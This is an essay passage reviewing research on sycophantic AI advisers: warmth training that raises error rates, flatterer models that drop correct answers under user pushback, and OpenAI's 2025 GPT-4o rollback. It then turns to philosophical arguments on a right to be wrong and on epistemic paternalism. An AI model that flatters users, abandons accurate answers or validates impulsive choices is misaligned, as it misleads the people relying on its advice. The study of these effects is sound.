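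Even an adviser who wants much the same things as the person he advises may distort his advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to someone who can also reject them all. He values the projects as she does but gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting them. He therefore sometimes recommends the project that will look better to her, even when another would be better for both of them.

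Like Prendergast's manager, an owner whose ratings accidentally turned her AI adviser into a flatterer often couldn't check whether a forecast was right, so she compared it with what she already thought. Because she never chose an agreeable adviser, she will make the forgetful owner's mistake from the start and treat an approval that is 71% reliable as if it were 91% reliable.

The joiner can do something about it if she knows how her adviser learns. A developer could reward the adviser when its forecasts match later sales, which would give users less influence over its answers, but the results of a second workshop may take years to arrive. A simpler option is for the joiner to stop rating answers to questions where she already knows what she hopes to hear, which is her nearest equivalent to giving up incentive pay.

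## What does an agreeable adviser do to the advice and to the person advised?

The four advisers compared earlier were invented, so they can't show how much damage a real flatterer does. To measure that, some researchers have made models more agreeable and counted their errors, while others have let people talk to agreeable models and recorded what happened to the people's judgment.

Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that models may give up correct answers when users challenge them, and that people's ratings can favour an agreeable answer even when it is no more truthful. More recent work on the effects of deliberately making a model more pleasant is closer to the joiner's question.

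### Can an owner buy warmth without errors?

The joiner might want only a kinder adviser. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model for kindness also changes the facts it gives. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations more warmly, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o. All five were 2024 versions, so current models might respond differently.

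The researchers tested each model before and after warmth training with questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest rise, 8.6 points, on medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.) When a question included a mistaken belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between warm and original models on questions without a mistaken belief widened from 7.43 points to 11.9. A worried owner who tells her adviser she thinks the forecast is fine is therefore asking the kind of question that warm models handle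 badly.

Retraining alone doesn't explain the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and the cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models did about as well as before on mathematics tests and still refused harmful requests. Only the smallest did worse on a test of general knowledge. If the joiner's contractor ran only standard tests like these, he could easily report that nothing had gone wrong.

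The experiment shows that an owner who asks for a change of manner can also get a change of substance. It doesn't show that this is unavoidable, because "warmth" here included more than manner. The rewriting instructions in the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included reassurance and "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings. A model trained on examples of people disagreeing kindly might do better, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using the responses of skilled therapists. Whether that would preserve both warmth and accuracy is an open question.

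Prompting a model to be warm is safer than training it to be. When the researchers gave three of the original models the same warmth instructions in a system prompt, accuracy usually fell less, and less consistently, than it had after training. One model's performance still dropped by up to 14 points when users stated a mistaken belief, but an owner can delete a prompt.

The joiner asked for an adviser that approves of her workshop as well as being warm. To produce that approval, the contractor would probably train it on examples of an adviser praising weak plans, which is close to training it on bad advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Betley and others showing that training on bad advice or insecure computer code can have much broader effects, including illegal recommendations and disturbing views. The warm models did not change this drastically, and nobody has shown that a flatterer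 would. But this work, together with the evidence that a trained persona can spread to other subjects, is a good reason to test the retrained adviser on more than loans.

### What agreement costs when the user pushes

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, prompted one model, GPT-5.4-mini, to play three characters. The candid one, which they call "objective", had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement but stay respectful. A mild flatterer could raise concerns gently, and a strong flatterer had instructions to agree even at the expense of the facts. Naveed and Fain also tested the model without any of these instructions for comparison.

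| Character | Correct on plain questions | Correct after repeated challenges | Told both sides of a quarrel they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 53% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 54% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Mild flatterer | 54% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strong flatterer | 54% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so only the differences within each column matter. When no user expressed a view, the four models did about equally well. In the second test, a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer, and the strong flatterer gave way almost every time. For the last column, each model read accounts of the same conflict from opposite sides.

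These results suggest that the strong flatterer could still answer correctly but abandoned its answers under pressure. An owner who asked it about something she had no opinion on might get a good reply and conclude that the flatterer was reliable. But the joiner asks about the loan every few days in new words, and her adviser can easily tell which answer she wants.

### OpenAI's accidental flatterer

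On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not describe a controlled experiment that isolated the cause.

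The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. In its first statement, posted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

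A small firm would find the same mistake harder to catch. OpenAI had expert testers and millions of users, but the joiner would judge the contractor's work mainly by whether she liked the answers. OpenAI could also undo the change within about a day because it had kept the old model, which gives the joiner another reason to save the original weights.

### How flattery affects people's judgment

The best-known experiments on users concern personal quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The strangers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in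 every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them at fault, and read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an agreeable or a disapproving model for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, people who received agreement rated themselves more in the right, by about 2 points and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval.

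One of the experiments also compared warm, human-sounding replies with neutral ones and found no significant difference in how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm to readers came from agreement, and friendliness had no detectable added effect. An owner could therefore reasonably want a friendly adviser, provided that training for friendliness doesn't also make it more agreeable.

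Participants rated the flattering adviser's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and in two of the experiments were 13% more likely to say they would consult it again.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that agreeable chatbots also made people's political views more extreme and left them overconfident. The three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants reported how strongly they supported gun control, and how certain they were, before the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. The researchers warn of people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI", as quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*,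 which was published while the study was still a preprint.

People can also become more confident without changing their minds. In a much smaller experiment, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, gave 31 people three moral dilemmas, including whether to support a sibling's failing business at the cost of a relationship. Each person discussed one dilemma with an AI that praised their choice, one with an AI that withheld all judgment and told them the decision was theirs, and one with an AI that set out both sides. People changed their choice in only 3.2% of sessions. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence rose by 9.0 points after praise, 8.4 after the AI withheld judgment, and 4.7 after a balanced discussion. They were also less open-minded after the two sycophantic conversations, in which the AI praised their choice or withheld judgment.

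The second figure matters to an owner who thinks she has found a harmless compromise. If the joiner trained her adviser never to praise the loan but always to tell her it was her decision, she might become almost as overconfident as if it had praised her. Telling the adviser not to discuss the loan is still different, because a conversation about the loan that contains no objection can feel like approval.

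Naveed and Fain found less effect on opinions. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the candid version, compared with 3.6% for the model without special instructions. This partly supports the joiner's feeling that candid advice is unsettling, though reducing a person's confidence may sometimes be part of an adviser's job.

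Extreme flattery increases the errors, and the ratings in the same experiment suggest that the owner would gain little from it in return. On a five-point scale, participants gave the candid version 3.66 for respect and the strong flatterer 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the candid version than with any other. But neither flatterer did significantly better than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with people a good deal. Naveed and Fain did not separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked how the candid version expressed its disagreement.

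### Three weeks with a flatterer

Most of these experiments lasted a single sitting, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems 12 times with an agreeable, a neutral or a challenging AI, and the rest had no assigned AI. The researchers chose topics where uncritical approval could do harm because people might be about to do something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

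The agreeable AI made people feel better and more understood after each conversation, and the feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks. By the end, people were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), but they spent no less time with other people. Their general mood was no better than that of users of the neutral or challenging AI. An owner who wants an agreeable adviser for comfort can therefore expect to enjoy the conversations, but has little reason from this study to expect other benefits.

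In an earlier experiment from the same project, 592 people discussed a problem with an agreeable or a neutral AI and then thought about raising it with someone they trusted. Those who had used the agreeable AI felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The effect was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If something similar happens at the joinery firm, the flattering adviser may also make the joiner less inclined to ask her bookkeeper.

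### Does knowing about the flattery remove its effect?

The joiner will say that these participants were fooled and that she wouldn't be, because she ordered the flattery herself. The result of the numerical example depended on whether the owner remembered the retraining and allowed for it, so it matters whether people can do this.

Cheng and colleagues come nearest to testing whether knowing about an adviser's flattery protects people from it. In their second experiment, 801 people read agreeable or disapproving replies, and the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies as worse, but its agreement influenced them about as much, so general distrust of AI gave them no detectable protection. Knowing about the flattery might still protect them, because people who are told only that an AI wrote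 a reply don't know that it leans in their favour.

Another result from that experiment is more favorable to the joiner. Agreeable replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and she has good reason to think hers isn't. But the researchers only measured these impressions and didn't vary them, so some people may have called the adviser objective because its reply had already convinced them. In that case, their belief in its objectivity wouldn't explain its influence.

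People also seem able to notice flattery and still be reassured by it. Participants in Ryu and colleagues' experiment rated the balanced AI as the most objective, so they could tell the styles apart, and they found the sycophantic conversations supportive but unproductive. Their confidence still rose almost twice as much after those conversations. But the experiment had only 31 participants, and noticing a style during a chat is different from knowing about it beforehand. Ryu and colleagues also point out that human flattery usually makes people suspicious because the flatterer wants something, whereas an AI has no obvious motive. The joiner knows why her adviser agrees with her, which might make her more suspicious than the participants were.

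People who choose a flatterer might also be less swayed by it, but the available evidence covers only what people choose. In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging AI without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. The study ended once participants had chosen, so it can't show whether people who pick an agreeable adviser for themselves are harder to mislead. The researchers say that warnings and openness about an AI's style, among other things, still need testing.

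Some users do catch flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately gave it weak business ideas, found that it supported them all, and called it a "yes man". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter, and is likely to hear agreement either way. The joiner could run a similar test by asking in one conversation whether her forecast is too high and in another whether it is too low.

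Noshin and colleagues also describe people who deliberately seek affirmation, often because they are isolated or dealing with trauma. Of the people in this research, they most resemble an owner who wants to be flattered. Their posts show that some of them value the affirmation, but can't show how it affected their judgment.

None of these experiments tested an owner who had ordered the retraining, or even a user who knew in advance that her adviser would agree with her. A direct test would let some people order an agreeable adviser, give others the same adviser without telling them it is agreeable, and compare the two groups' decisions some weeks later. Until someone runs such a test, the joiner has no good evidence that knowing about the flattery will protect her, and her critics can't cite the existing experiments as proof that it won't.

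### Compared with what?

Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that experiments like these can't show whether flattering AI harms people overall, because that depends on what they would have done without it. In the live quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, the alternative was a model instructed to see the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people seek out an adviser like that after an argument. The 49% figure comes from comparing AI with strangers on the internet and advice columnists. Most people would probably talk to a spouse or a friend instead, and Tappin suggests that friends and family may flatter at least as much as AI does.

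He describes an experiment in which people who chatted with an AI for 15 minutes felt less lonely afterwards, while those who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. But chatting with an anonymous stranger online helped about as much as chatting with the AI.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral adviser because people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues included one by having a second AI step remove validating language from the replies, and the agreeable AI looked less harmful in comparison. Over the three weeks, it left people no more certain of their views and no less intellectually humble than the neutral AI did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who used the agreeable AI did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who used the neutral one. The large effects that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come partly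 from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Ryu and colleagues found that sycophancy raised confidence more than a balanced conversation did, but they studied far fewer people.

Tappin's objection is weaker in the joiner's case because, before the retraining, she had a candid adviser that had read her accounts and did not condemn her for wanting a second workshop. If she retrains it to flatter her, she loses its warnings. The objection is stronger if someone stops her from retraining it, because she might then abandon the adviser and ask the cousin who likes all her plans, which could leave her no better informed than the retrained adviser would.

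### From quarrels to loans

Most of this evidence concerns personal disputes and may not carry over to business. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, but the joiner's plan has no injured party whose feelings she might overlook. She can also look at her accounts, and her lender will probably check the forecast before approving the loan. If sales fall short, she will learn that she was wrong, while someone who wrongly believes she won an argument may never find out.

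On the other hand, flattery about a forecast can be plainly false in a way that flattery about a quarrel often isn't, and a false forecast can bankrupt a firm. In this respect, business advice is closer to the tests of medical and factual questions than to the Reddit disputes. It is also closer to an experiment by Bo and colleagues, cited by Naveed and Fain, in which sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their own misconceptions in a technical task.

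The task closest to office work in these studies had a more reassuring result. Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions of the model. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. But the task was fairly easy, and a writer can reread her email to see whether it makes sense, while the joiner has no similar way to check next winter's sales.

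Political decisions are harder still to judge from this evidence. The experiments on gun control and the four-day week measured what private citizens thought after short conversations. A minister usually has officials, colleagues and opponents who will tell her she is wrong, and they may correct a flattering adviser's advice. None of the experiments measured whether she would still listen to them after months of hearing from the adviser that she was right.

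## Does respect for autonomy include a right to be wrong?

Suppose the joiner's critics are right, and flattery misleads owners who order it as easily as it misleads everyone else. The joiner takes the loan, the winter is slow, and her firm can't keep up the repayments. Retraining the adviser would have been a mistake, but that wouldn't mean anyone should have stopped her. People marry the wrong person or put their savings into a restaurant, and their friends, however worried, mostly accept that these are their own mistakes to make. Philosophers and lawyers worked out versions of this right to be wrong long before anyone could retrain an adviser.

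### Mill on a person's own good

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill meant this principle to restrain public opinion as well as the law, and he limited it to people "of full age, and the ordinary amount of understanding".

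Mill thought people should try to correct one another's mistakes, but only by persuasion. He called for a "great increase of disinterested exertion to promote the good of others", and he thought people could even press advice on someone who hadn't asked for it, provided that she made the final decision. The joiner's brother may therefore tell her every Sunday that the sales forecast is too high, but he may not restore her AI adviser's old weights while she is out.

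One of Mill's reasons was that the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the person. Mill concluded that when the public interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

This reason supports the joiner better on some questions than on others. Nobody knows better than she does how much she wants a second workshop, but an adviser that has read the accounts may well be a better judge of next winter's sales. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), complained that Mill had imagined a typical adult as a middle-aged man who knows what he wants and isn't easily swayed by outside influences. Hart thought real people know their own interests less well than this, and he accepted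 some laws that protect people from themselves.

Mill's other main reason is that choosing exercises our mental and moral powers, which he compared to muscles that grow stronger only with use. A person who lets others choose her plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, whereas one who chooses for herself has to observe, reason, decide and then stick to her decision. If the joiner's brother and her bank made sure that she never borrowed unwisely, her firm would be safer, but she would get no practice at judging loans. This is a reason to allow bad choices too, because nobody gets much practice if others let her act only when she is right. But it depends on her doing the judging, and an owner who leaves that to her adviser gets less practice, whether or not the adviser is candid.

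### A right to do wrong

Mill explains why it may be unwise to stop people from choosing badly. It sounds stranger to say that they have a right to choose badly, and some people have thought this a contradiction. Abraham Lincoln used this point against Stephen Douglas in 1858, when Douglas wanted to let each territory decide whether to allow slavery. Lincoln argued that if slavery was wrong, Douglas could not logically say that anybody had a right to it.

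The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended the idea in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981). In one of his examples, a man wins a lottery fairly, spends all the money on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. Many people would say that he acts wrongly but that nobody may take the money from him. Waldron saw no contradiction in this, because calling the choice wrong criticises what the man does, while calling it his right limits what others may do to him. Pomona College's class notes, *Rights to Do Wrong*, explain this with Hohfeld's distinction between liberties and claims. If the winner has a duty to give, he has no liberty to keep everything, but he can still have a claim that others not force him to give. Hohfeld's guest at the shrimp salad had the reverse, a liberty but no claim.

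Besides showing that such a right is possible, Waldron argued that rights would protect very little without it. He divided acts into those that are morally required, forbidden or indifferent. If rights never covered forbidden acts, a person with a duty would be free only to do it, so she would have no choice for a right to protect. She would have a real choice only between morally indifferent acts, such as choosing one flavour of ice cream or another. But people want rights mainly for decisions that matter, such as how to vote and whom to marry, and those are the decisions they can get badly wrong.

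In "On the Alleged Right to Do Wrong" (1983), the political theorist William Galston rejected Waldron's conclusion. One difficulty for Waldron is that the importance of a choice can't be enough to protect it. Whether to kill a rival is also an important decision, and nobody has a right to make it wrongly. Something else must explain why the lottery winner's meanness is protected and murder isn't. Perhaps seizing people's winnings would do more harm than their meanness does. If so, that harm is the reason to leave the winner alone, and a right to do wrong may add nothing to it.

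Enoch (2002), in *A right to violate one's duty*, defended a more exact version of the idea. Enoch thought that anyone who takes rights seriously has to accept that some rights protect people who violate their duties. "Wrong" can mean anything from wicked to slightly ungenerous, so a critic can always reply that the protected conduct wasn't really wrong. That reply is harder to make about a breach of duty. A woman who promised to visit her aunt and stays at home has broken a duty, but her cousins still may not force her to go. Ori Herstein similarly argues in *Defending the right to do wrong* (2012) that people need some protected choice to do wrong in order to live autonomously and form their own moral characters.

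Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, offers a narrower account that deals with the murder example. On this view, rights protect only acts whose morality people can reasonably dispute, so they don't protect acts that are unquestionably wrong.

The joiner needs a weaker right than the ones these writers were debating. If only she loses from her mistake, it is imprudent but breaks no duty to anyone else, so she has a liberty to make it. It would be odd if the lottery winner had a claim against interference and she had none. Her choice also passes Callaghan's test, since reasonable people disagree about whether a small firm should borrow to expand. But all these arguments depend on the choice being hers, and a firm's owner seldom risks only her own money.

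### Unwise decisions in law and care

The law of England and Wales explicitly protects unwise decisions. Under section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone must assume that an adult has the capacity to make her own decisions unless there is proof that she lacks it, and nobody may treat her as unable to make a decision "merely because" it is unwise. The government's explanatory notes to the Act describe this as a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions" that others may not think are in her best interests. If she lacks capacity, others may decide for her, but they must act in her best interests.

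The Act's test of capacity concerns how a person decides. Someone lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of their mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate their decision. In a 2015 case, *King's College Hospital v C*, a woman who had damaged her kidneys in a suicide attempt refused dialysis because she felt she had lost her sparkle and did not want to grow old without it. Her doctors thought her kidneys would probably recover. The judge accepted that many people would find her decision unwise and some would find it immoral. He still ruled that the hospital had not shown that she lacked capacity, and she died soon afterwards.

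If C could refuse dialysis, the joiner can certainly take out a loan. But C's doctors had told her that she would probably recover, and the judge asked whether she could weigh what they said. The joiner had also heard the warnings about the loan several times when she ordered the retraining. When she asks about buying a van a year later, she will be just as capable of weighing a warning, but her retrained adviser may not give her one.

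Disability care has a related idea, the "dignity of risk". The phrase comes from Robert Perske, who ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities and had visited care programmes in Denmark and Sweden. Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, argued that reasonable risks should be part of disabled people's daily lives in America, as they were in those countries. He feared that the natural wish to protect them could endanger their dignity and keep them from the ordinary experience of taking risks.

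*Dignity of risk* (2011), a post on a health care ethics blog, describes a disabled young man who might choke when he eats but takes great pleasure in his meals. His family and doctors have to ask how much risk is acceptable. The joiner could say that if he may risk choking to enjoy his meals, she may risk her firm for a second workshop. That seems right, but Perske was defending reasonable risks, and the joiner will find it hard to tell which risks are reasonable if her adviser understates them.

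### The right not to know

The nearest precedent for what the joiner wants comes from medicine, where some patients would rather not hear their test results. Article 10 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), often called the Oviedo Convention, entitles people to know any information collected about their health but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". Britain and the United States have not ratified the convention, so it does not bind them.

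According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, patients may have their own reasons for not wanting to know about their health. A patient can validly consent to having a cyst removed, for example, without wishing to learn what it is. But countries may make exceptions in the patient's own interest or to protect other people. A doctor might tell a patient about a predisposition to a disease if the patient could not otherwise take steps to prevent it.

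Philosophers have argued about the right not to know mostly in connection with genetic tests. Roberto Andorno (2004) imagines Peter, who takes part in a study of mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease and declines to learn his own result. The case for respecting his wish starts from the right to know. Takala (1999), in *The Right to Genetic Ignorance Confirmed*, notes that liberals usually base that right on self-determination, and partly on the need to check the authorities' control over people. Self-determination also seems to cover the choice not to know. The result might help Peter or make him miserable, and on Takala's view he should judge which matters more. If the researchers tell him anyway, they take that decision from him, a point *The Right to Know* attributes to Andorno. Peter also loses an option for good, because he could have asked for the result later but can't forget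 it at will. Andorno would limit the right not to know to people who explicitly claim it, and would let it give way when someone else would otherwise come to serious harm.

Harris and Keywood (2001), in *Ignorance, information and autonomy*, deny that autonomy can support such a right. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy means governing one's own life, which is more than being at liberty to do as one likes.
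2. Nobody can govern her life without the information on which her important choices depend.
3. Someone who refuses that information is therefore not in a position to govern her life.
4. So she can't appeal to autonomy to defend a right to refuse it.

If this argument works against Peter, it also works against the joiner, whose important choice depends on the sales forecast. She could still appeal to mere liberty, or to something other than autonomy, such as privacy or her peace of mind.

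Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, think both sides have overstated their case. Savulescu himself had earlier written that autonomous choice requires true beliefs. The paper distinguishes decisions that use medical information, such as whether to have children, from decisions about whether to receive it. A woman whose parent has Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, has a 50% chance of developing it. She can learn everything about the disease and the risks of not being tested, then decide against the test. That decision can be fully autonomous even though it makes some of her later decisions less autonomous.

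Davies and Savulescu also reject the idea that people who lack the information needed for autonomy have no autonomy at all. Joe, for example, refuses a test for Huntington's today, while Elizabeth lived in the nineteenth century, when no such test existed. If Joe isn't autonomous because he lacks his result, then Elizabeth wasn't either, and nor was almost anyone else in history. If only obtainable information counts, Elizabeth was autonomous and Joe isn't, even though he may know everything she knew and more. It makes more sense to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Joe has less of it than he could have, but he may still have enough to run his life. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, similarly argues that people who decline genetic tests can still direct their own lives.

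But Davies and Savulescu don't think people can autonomously refuse information when they have no idea what it concerns. Suppose a doctor says only that something has come up in a patient's results, and the patient refuses to hear more. In their view, the patient hasn't made even a minimally informed decision.

Davies and Savulescu take this limit from an example in *On Liberty*, where a traveller is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill would let someone hold the traveller back long enough to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river, but would not let anyone stop him once he understands the danger. They also imagine a traveller who knows that the bridge is rickety and meets an engineer who has just tested it and offers to tell him whether it will bear his weight. It would be bizarre to refuse, unless he meant to cross whatever the answer was, perhaps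 because the love of his life was on the other side.

The joiner may feel that way about her second workshop. If she would open it whatever the forecast, she has a reason not to hear the forecast, and her refusal is well informed because the adviser has already told her what is wrong with the plan. But the retraining also stops warnings about plans she hasn't thought of yet. For those plans, she is more like the patient who doesn't know what his results show.

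Davies and Savulescu also consider an argument that patients need an absolute veto over what they hear, because doctors might misuse a power to decide for them. An owner could make the same argument about developers, who otherwise decide which unwelcome truths millions of people hear. Davies and Savulescu reject the absolute veto as too cautious, because doctors who could never raise a subject without permission would struggle to do their jobs, and other patients would suffer as a result. The worry about misuse is stronger for developers, since patients usually have more doctors to choose from than the public has leading AI companies.

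Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, argues that a patient may have a duty to find out about her health, because avoidable ignorance can wrong other people, for example by placing greater demands on a public health service. In Davies's view she still has a right to control what doctors tell her, which makes it a right to do wrong of the kind Waldron defended. The right holds only against particular people. Davies and Savulescu note that a father who learns he has Huntington's may tell his daughter, even though this reveals her own risk. Similarly, the joiner's bookkeeper may mention the repayments whenever he likes.

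Dive's *From a Right to a Preference* argues that not wanting to know is better described as a preference than a right, so a doctor can take it into account without owing the patient silence. Even if Peter has the full right, it only allows him to refuse his result and doesn't entitle him to a letter saying that he is clear. The equivalent for the joiner would be an adviser that stayed silent about the loan, but she has paid for one that tells her the loan is sound.

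### Interfering with someone's inquiry

Warning the traveller at the bridge may be a small interference, but its purpose is to improve his beliefs. Epistemic paternalism has the same purpose but goes further, interfering with how people inquire without consulting them. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term in "Epistemic Paternalism" (1991), and his main example was the law of evidence. Judges often stop jurors from hearing about a defendant's past crimes, because jurors may give them too much weight. Good reasoning seems to require people to use all the evidence they have, but Goldman argued that this rule covers only the evidence jurors already have and doesn't require a judge to show them everything. He thought a judge can be justified in withholding some evidence if jurors reach more accurate verdicts without it.

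Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij went further in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). He argued that people can't rely on themselves to correct their biases, because they are also overconfident. Someone who thinks her judgment is sound sees no need for a remedy, so she won't adopt one voluntarily even if it works. One of his examples is requiring doctors to use statistical prediction models, which often make more accurate diagnoses than unaided clinicians do. He set two conditions on such interference. The case for improving people's beliefs must not conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones, and the evidence must indicate that the practice is likely to leave everyone it affects better informed than the alternatives would.

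The joiner seems to be the kind of person Ahlstrom-Vij had in mind. The adviser on her office computer could have corrected her overconfidence, and she paid someone to make it more agreeable. A rule that kept the adviser candid would interfere with how she inquires, without consulting her, in order to improve her beliefs.

She can reply that jurors and doctors make decisions about other people. A juror's mistake may send a defendant to prison, so judges have a reason to control what jurors hear that has nothing to do with the jurors' own good. She could add that if a friend hid a newspaper from her because he thought she would misread it, most people would find that insulting, even if he was right about her.

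Those who write the rules are also prone to bias, and probably no less overconfident than the joiner is. Ahlstrom-Vij's demand for evidence is meant to guard against this, but somebody still has to judge the evidence. Mill would add that people who never meet misleading information don't learn to see through it. This objection applies more to hiding evidence from people than to giving them more of it, which is what a candid adviser does for the joiner.

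The philosopher Emma Bullock raises a different problem in "Knowing and Not-Knowing for Your Own Good" (2018) by asking why improving someone's beliefs matters. If accurate beliefs matter because they make a person's life go better, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism, and Mill's objections apply in full. If they matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that would justify interfering with anyone. For example, nobody thinks the state may make the joiner learn the capitals of South America, even though that would improve her beliefs.

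A supporter of a candour rule would probably say the rule matters because the owner could lose her firm. That is a serious reason, but it appeals to her own good, which Mill didn't think was enough to justify interference. The supporter would also have to meet Ahlstrom-Vij's demand for evidence, and no experiment has yet tested such a rule on owners like her.

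## Does a right to be wrong cover tools that shape one's beliefs?

If the joiner takes the loan and the winter is slow, she can learn from the mistake. Retraining her AI adviser is different because it changes how likely she is to notice her mistakes. Defenders of a right to be wrong mostly had ordinary bad decisions in mind, and it isn't obvious that the right also covers retraining.

Suppose a man takes the battery out of his smoke alarm because it goes off whenever he makes toast. If he is right that his kitchen is safe, this does no harm, but if he is wrong, he will find out later than he would have with a working alarm. Similarly, the joiner may be right about the second workshop and still have removed a warning she would have had if she were wrong.

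The owner can still discover her mistakes in other ways after retraining the adviser. Her accounts are accurate, her bookkeeper can read them, and unpaid suppliers will call. An owner who works alone and asks the adviser about everything would lose far more from the same retraining.

### Mill on correcting mistakes

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people's opinions are on the whole sensible because people can correct their errors through discussion and experience. He thought they need both, because few facts are clear without interpretation. He didn't credit intelligence, since he believed that on any question without an obvious answer, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging, and the hundredth is only better by comparison. He concluded that we can rely on human judgment only while the means of correcting it are "kept constantly at hand". He noted that even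 the Roman Catholic Church, which he called the most intolerant of churches, listened to a devil's advocate before canonizing anyone.

The joiner's accounts needed interpreting, and the candid adviser told her what they implied about the repayments. By Mill's standard, she has less reason to trust her optimism after the retraining than before, even if the workshop succeeds.

Critics can't use this passage to justify a ban, though. Mill was attacking people who silence an opinion so that others can't hear it. He said he didn't object to someone merely feeling sure of a doctrine. He objected to deciding the question for other people without letting them hear the other side, and the joiner has decided it only for herself.

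### The contract of slavery

Critics do better with the case in which Mill refused to let a person's own choice stand. In chapter 5 he considered a man who sells himself as a slave, and he agreed with the law of most countries that the contract should be void. His reasoning runs:

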